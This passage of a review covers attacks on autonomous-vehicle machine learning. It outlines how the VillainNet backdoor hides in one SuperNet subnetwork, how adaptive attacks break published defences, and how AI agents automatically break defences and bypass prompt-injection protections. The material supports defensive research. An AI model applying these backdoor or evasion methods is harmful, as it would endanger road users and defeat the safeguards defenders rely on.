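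Sagduyu and colleagues counter this by giving each supposedly honest training message a suspicion score. The score rises if the message resembles malicious ones, if its nearest neighbours in the data are malicious, or if many near-identical copies exist. The defence relabels the most suspicious messages and removes some of the others. This kept the attack's success low, but the copies exist only because the attack writes the same values into every message. An attacker who varied the values would remove that clue. The published results cover only the original attack.

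The problem extends beyond detectors. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a shared model that predicts where other vehicles will go, and common defences failed to stop it.

### A backdoor in one network out of billions

A manufacturer can test a retrained model for backdoors before release. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) showed how an attacker could make that test require much more work for a SuperNet, a large neural network that contains many smaller ones, called subnetworks, which share its parameters. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm and a faster one on a clear day. One widely used design contains up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks.

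Ordinary poisoning spreads through a SuperNet's shared parameters. In one experiment, fine-tuning a SuperNet on road signs with a black square as the trigger put the backdoor in nearly every subnetwork, so a defender could find it by testing almost any of them. VillainNet confines the backdoor to a chosen subnetwork. At each step, it trains that subnetwork to give the wrong answer when the trigger is present and trains a randomly drawn subnetwork to give the right answer. The correction to the random subnetwork is stronger the more that subnetwork differs from the chosen one.

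The backdoor attack succeeded about 99% of the time, roughly as often as ordinary poisoning. A defender had to sample an average of 66 subnetworks to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If each random test has a one in 66 chance of finding the backdoor, 66 tests find it only 64% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 200 tests.

If a car switches between ten subnetworks, the manufacturer can test those ten and lock out the rest instead of testing at random. A defender who switches between models to confuse attackers likewise has to check each model they add.

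The attacker also needs considerable access, which could come through a malicious employee, malware on the training servers or a SuperNet that the manufacturer downloads. Oygenblik and colleagues hypothesise that poisoned updates from vehicles could be another route. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* says the attack would give attackers control of the vehicle. The experiments support a narrower claim, since they tested the classification of road signs and small pictures of everyday objects, not a vehicle.

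### Practice targets and misplaced trust

Researchers publish models, code and recorded traffic so that others can check their work, but attackers can practise on the same material. This helps attackers most when the published system closely resembles the one in the car. For example, recordings of similar CAN traffic were almost as useful to attackers as a detector's actual training data. But attacks on traffic-sign recognition that were designed on research models mostly failed on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

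Keeping research secret would also hinder defenders, who need the same data to find weaknesses first. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, argues that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone publishes them and that secrecy mainly helps the attackers who would find them anyway. That argument is strongest when the owner can fix the flaw quickly, so it is weaker for a car that stays on the road for 15 years and rarely receives updates.

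Confidence in a detector could do more harm than publication. Suppose a car uses safety messages only to warn its driver, so a false message causes little harm. Its manufacturer adds a detector that blocks 95% of false messages, then lets the remaining messages control the car's speed. If a false message that gets through is now more than 20 times as harmful as before, the expected harm rises even though the detector still blocks 95% of them. In the simulation by Gaber and colleagues, a false report caused a crash because messages directly controlled the car's speed.

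Detector experiments keep the rest of the car unchanged, so they cannot measure how often designers replace a stronger safeguard with a detector. This risk suggests testing whether the car would remain safe if any new detector accepted everything. A detector that passes can still be useless, but it will not have replaced a stronger safeguard.

### The record of defences under adaptive attack

Published defences against adversarial examples have often failed once attackers took them into account. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detection methods in 2017. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight defences in 2018, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 in 2020, and Croce and colleagues broke nine in 2022.

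Many defences looked strong because they disrupted the attacker's gradient without removing the model's errors. If a defence rounds each pixel before the network processes it, a tiny change to the pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack that relies on it makes no progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

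Athalye and colleagues argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that every proposed defence should be tested against an attack built after the defence is complete. They also recommend scoring a defence by the most effective attack on each image. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, the defence has 50% accuracy against either attack alone, but zero against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

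The 13 defences broken in 2020 were harder targets because their designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues found that some of those attacks were poorly suited to the defence. In one case, the adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defence, which they call a red flag. The designers had averaged several finished perturbations, each from a weak attack. Averaging the gradients at every step would have made the attack stronger.

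A similar warning sign appeared in vehicle research, in the white-box tests of the CANdito intrusion detector.

Researchers know that defences need strong adaptive tests, but they still often omit them. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations of defences for language models use only attacks that do not adapt. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) observes that adaptive attacks on AI agents, language models that act through software tools, are largely unexplored.

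*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against injected instructions on five language models, using an attacker that adapted to each defence without access to its internals. Fixed tests often overestimated the protection, and many defences either were insecure or made the agent much less useful. It also cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers with full knowledge and large computing resources succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. These results matter for experimental driving systems that use language models and can mistake a written sign for a command. They are less relevant to a detector that processes only speeds and positions, where messages have to obey the laws of motion.

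*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that most "adaptive" attacks are better described as adapted, because researchers configure them once for a fixed defence and neither side changes during the attack. A roadside attacker has little chance to learn while a vehicle passes once, but an attacker who queries a purchased control unit can change the attack after every answer. The defender could also adapt, for instance by giving misleading answers to anyone who appears to be probing the model.

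### Attacks that AI agents find

Breaking each defence used to require an expert. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do it instead. They collected 51 defence implementations from research code and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter each image by no more than a fixed amount. It succeeded if it reduced the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

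The agent first got the defended model running in a usable form, then made its gradient computable, tried a single gradient step, and finally extended the attack to many steps. In the March 2025 preprint, the best agent broke 21% of the research defences. Another agent broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the research ones. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that one newer model broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the simplified ones. An ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%.

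The best agent in the preprint failed to break 40 research defences, and in half of those cases it never got the model to run in the required form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library. Much of the remaining protection therefore came from untidy code rather than the defences themselves, and agents with better programming ability would overcome it.

Agents have become much stronger since then, so the 2025 scores probably understate what they can do now. In *Claudini*, agents searched for new white-box attacks on language models and produced algorithms that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods tested. In *ExploitGym* (2026), which covers ordinary software vulnerabilities, the two best agents turned 157 and 120 of them into working exploits within a two-hour limit when standard protections were off.

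Automated analysis helps attackers most when they have the detector's code or a copy they can run. It makes attacks easier to find, but not much easier to carry out. An agent may find a pattern that misleads a lane detector, but someone still has to print it and lay it on a road. Attacks with false V2X or CAN messages have no such physical step, so automation should reduce the total effort more. Manufacturers can use the same agents before release, with the advantage of full access to the model.

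### What defences achieve against ordinary attackers

A successful laboratory attack is little evidence of how many people would attempt it. A defence that stops unskilled attackers can reduce harm even if an expert could break it quickly. *ExploitGym* found that enabling standard software protections substantially reduced the success of the agents it tested, though not to zero.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) gives a similar example for image classifiers. Its defence targets attackers who can only submit images and see the scores the model returns. It adjusts those scores to steer the attacker in the wrong direction without changing the predicted class. After 100 queries, the defended model was 81% accurate on the attacked images. Two adaptive attacks reduced this to 63% and 57%. A second version of the defence, which made the scores rise and fall in waves, kept accuracy at about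 76% against both.

The defence's designers argue that an attacker would first need extra queries to find out which defence is in place. This hinders the attacker when the operator can limit queries, but an attacker with a copy of the model can query it without limit. The designers also devised the adaptive attacks themselves, and an outsider might find better ones.

Car thieves who inject forged messages through exposed CAN wiring need to know little about machine learning, because they don't have to fool a model. A simple timing rule could detect the extra messages, but it helps only if the car responds in time, for example by not starting.

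Researchers who took control of real cars also used conventional flaws. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) describes how a team reached the brakes and steering of a Jeep in 2015 through its entertainment system. Another team entered a Tesla through its wireless connection and web browser, then sent messages on the CAN bus. Tesla responded with over-the-air software updates. Neither attack required a model to misclassify anything, so better adversarial training would not have prevented either.

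*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) reports that many engineers regard adversarial examples as a performance problem more than a security problem, and that conventional vulnerabilities seem to be more common in practice. This is a reasonable view of current priorities for a manufacturer with a limited budget. A car that misses a pedestrian in fog needs fixing even if nobody attacks it, and fog affects far more journeys than attacks do.

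Ordinary tests don't reliably measure security, because random errors are rarely the worst possible ones and rarely occur together, while an attacker looks for the worst case and can repeat it. A defence against attacks can also make a system perform worse in normal use. Adversarial training, for example, made Sun and colleagues' LiDAR detectors less accurate on partly hidden cars, which are common in traffic. If attacks are rare enough, such a defence could cause more collisions than it prevents.

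### Evidence from real roads

Fernández Llorca and colleagues sort vulnerabilities into four levels. At the first level, researchers have shown a weakness in an algorithm that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. At the second, the task is relevant to driving. At the third, the weakness appears in a vehicle or on a test vehicle under safe conditions. The fourth covers exploits against cars on the road.

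Four of the five evasion attacks they selected are at the second level, and one, on traffic signs, reaches the third. The incidents they place at or near the fourth level, including a Tesla's collision with a truck, probably had innocent causes. They write that people generally assume real incidents with vision systems are not attacks. They also knew of no poisoning incident involving vehicles.

That was the position in early 2024, and someone may have attacked a vehicle in this way since. A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that no attacks had happened, because a successful evasion attack can look like an ordinary error. A sticker may fall off, or the attacker may remove the laser, before anyone investigates. Police usually record the scene and the damage, but the sensor data may be proprietary and hard to obtain without the manufacturer's help. Fernández Llorca and colleagues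 add that investigators often lack training in automated systems.

To confirm an attack, investigators would need evidence of both what caused the failure and what someone intended. They would have to recover the altered object or find the false signal in the recorded data, and show that the same software behaves correctly without it. Evidence of who placed the object, and why, would distinguish an attack from vandalism or a shadow that happened to confuse the software.

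If a defence is deterministic and the car has stored its sensor data, software version and internal state, engineers can replay the recording and reproduce an error exactly. They can then remove the suspicious pattern from the images and see whether the error disappears. A randomised defence makes this harder, because the replay may use different random numbers and give a different answer. The car would also have to record its random numbers and keep them secret until an investigator needed them.
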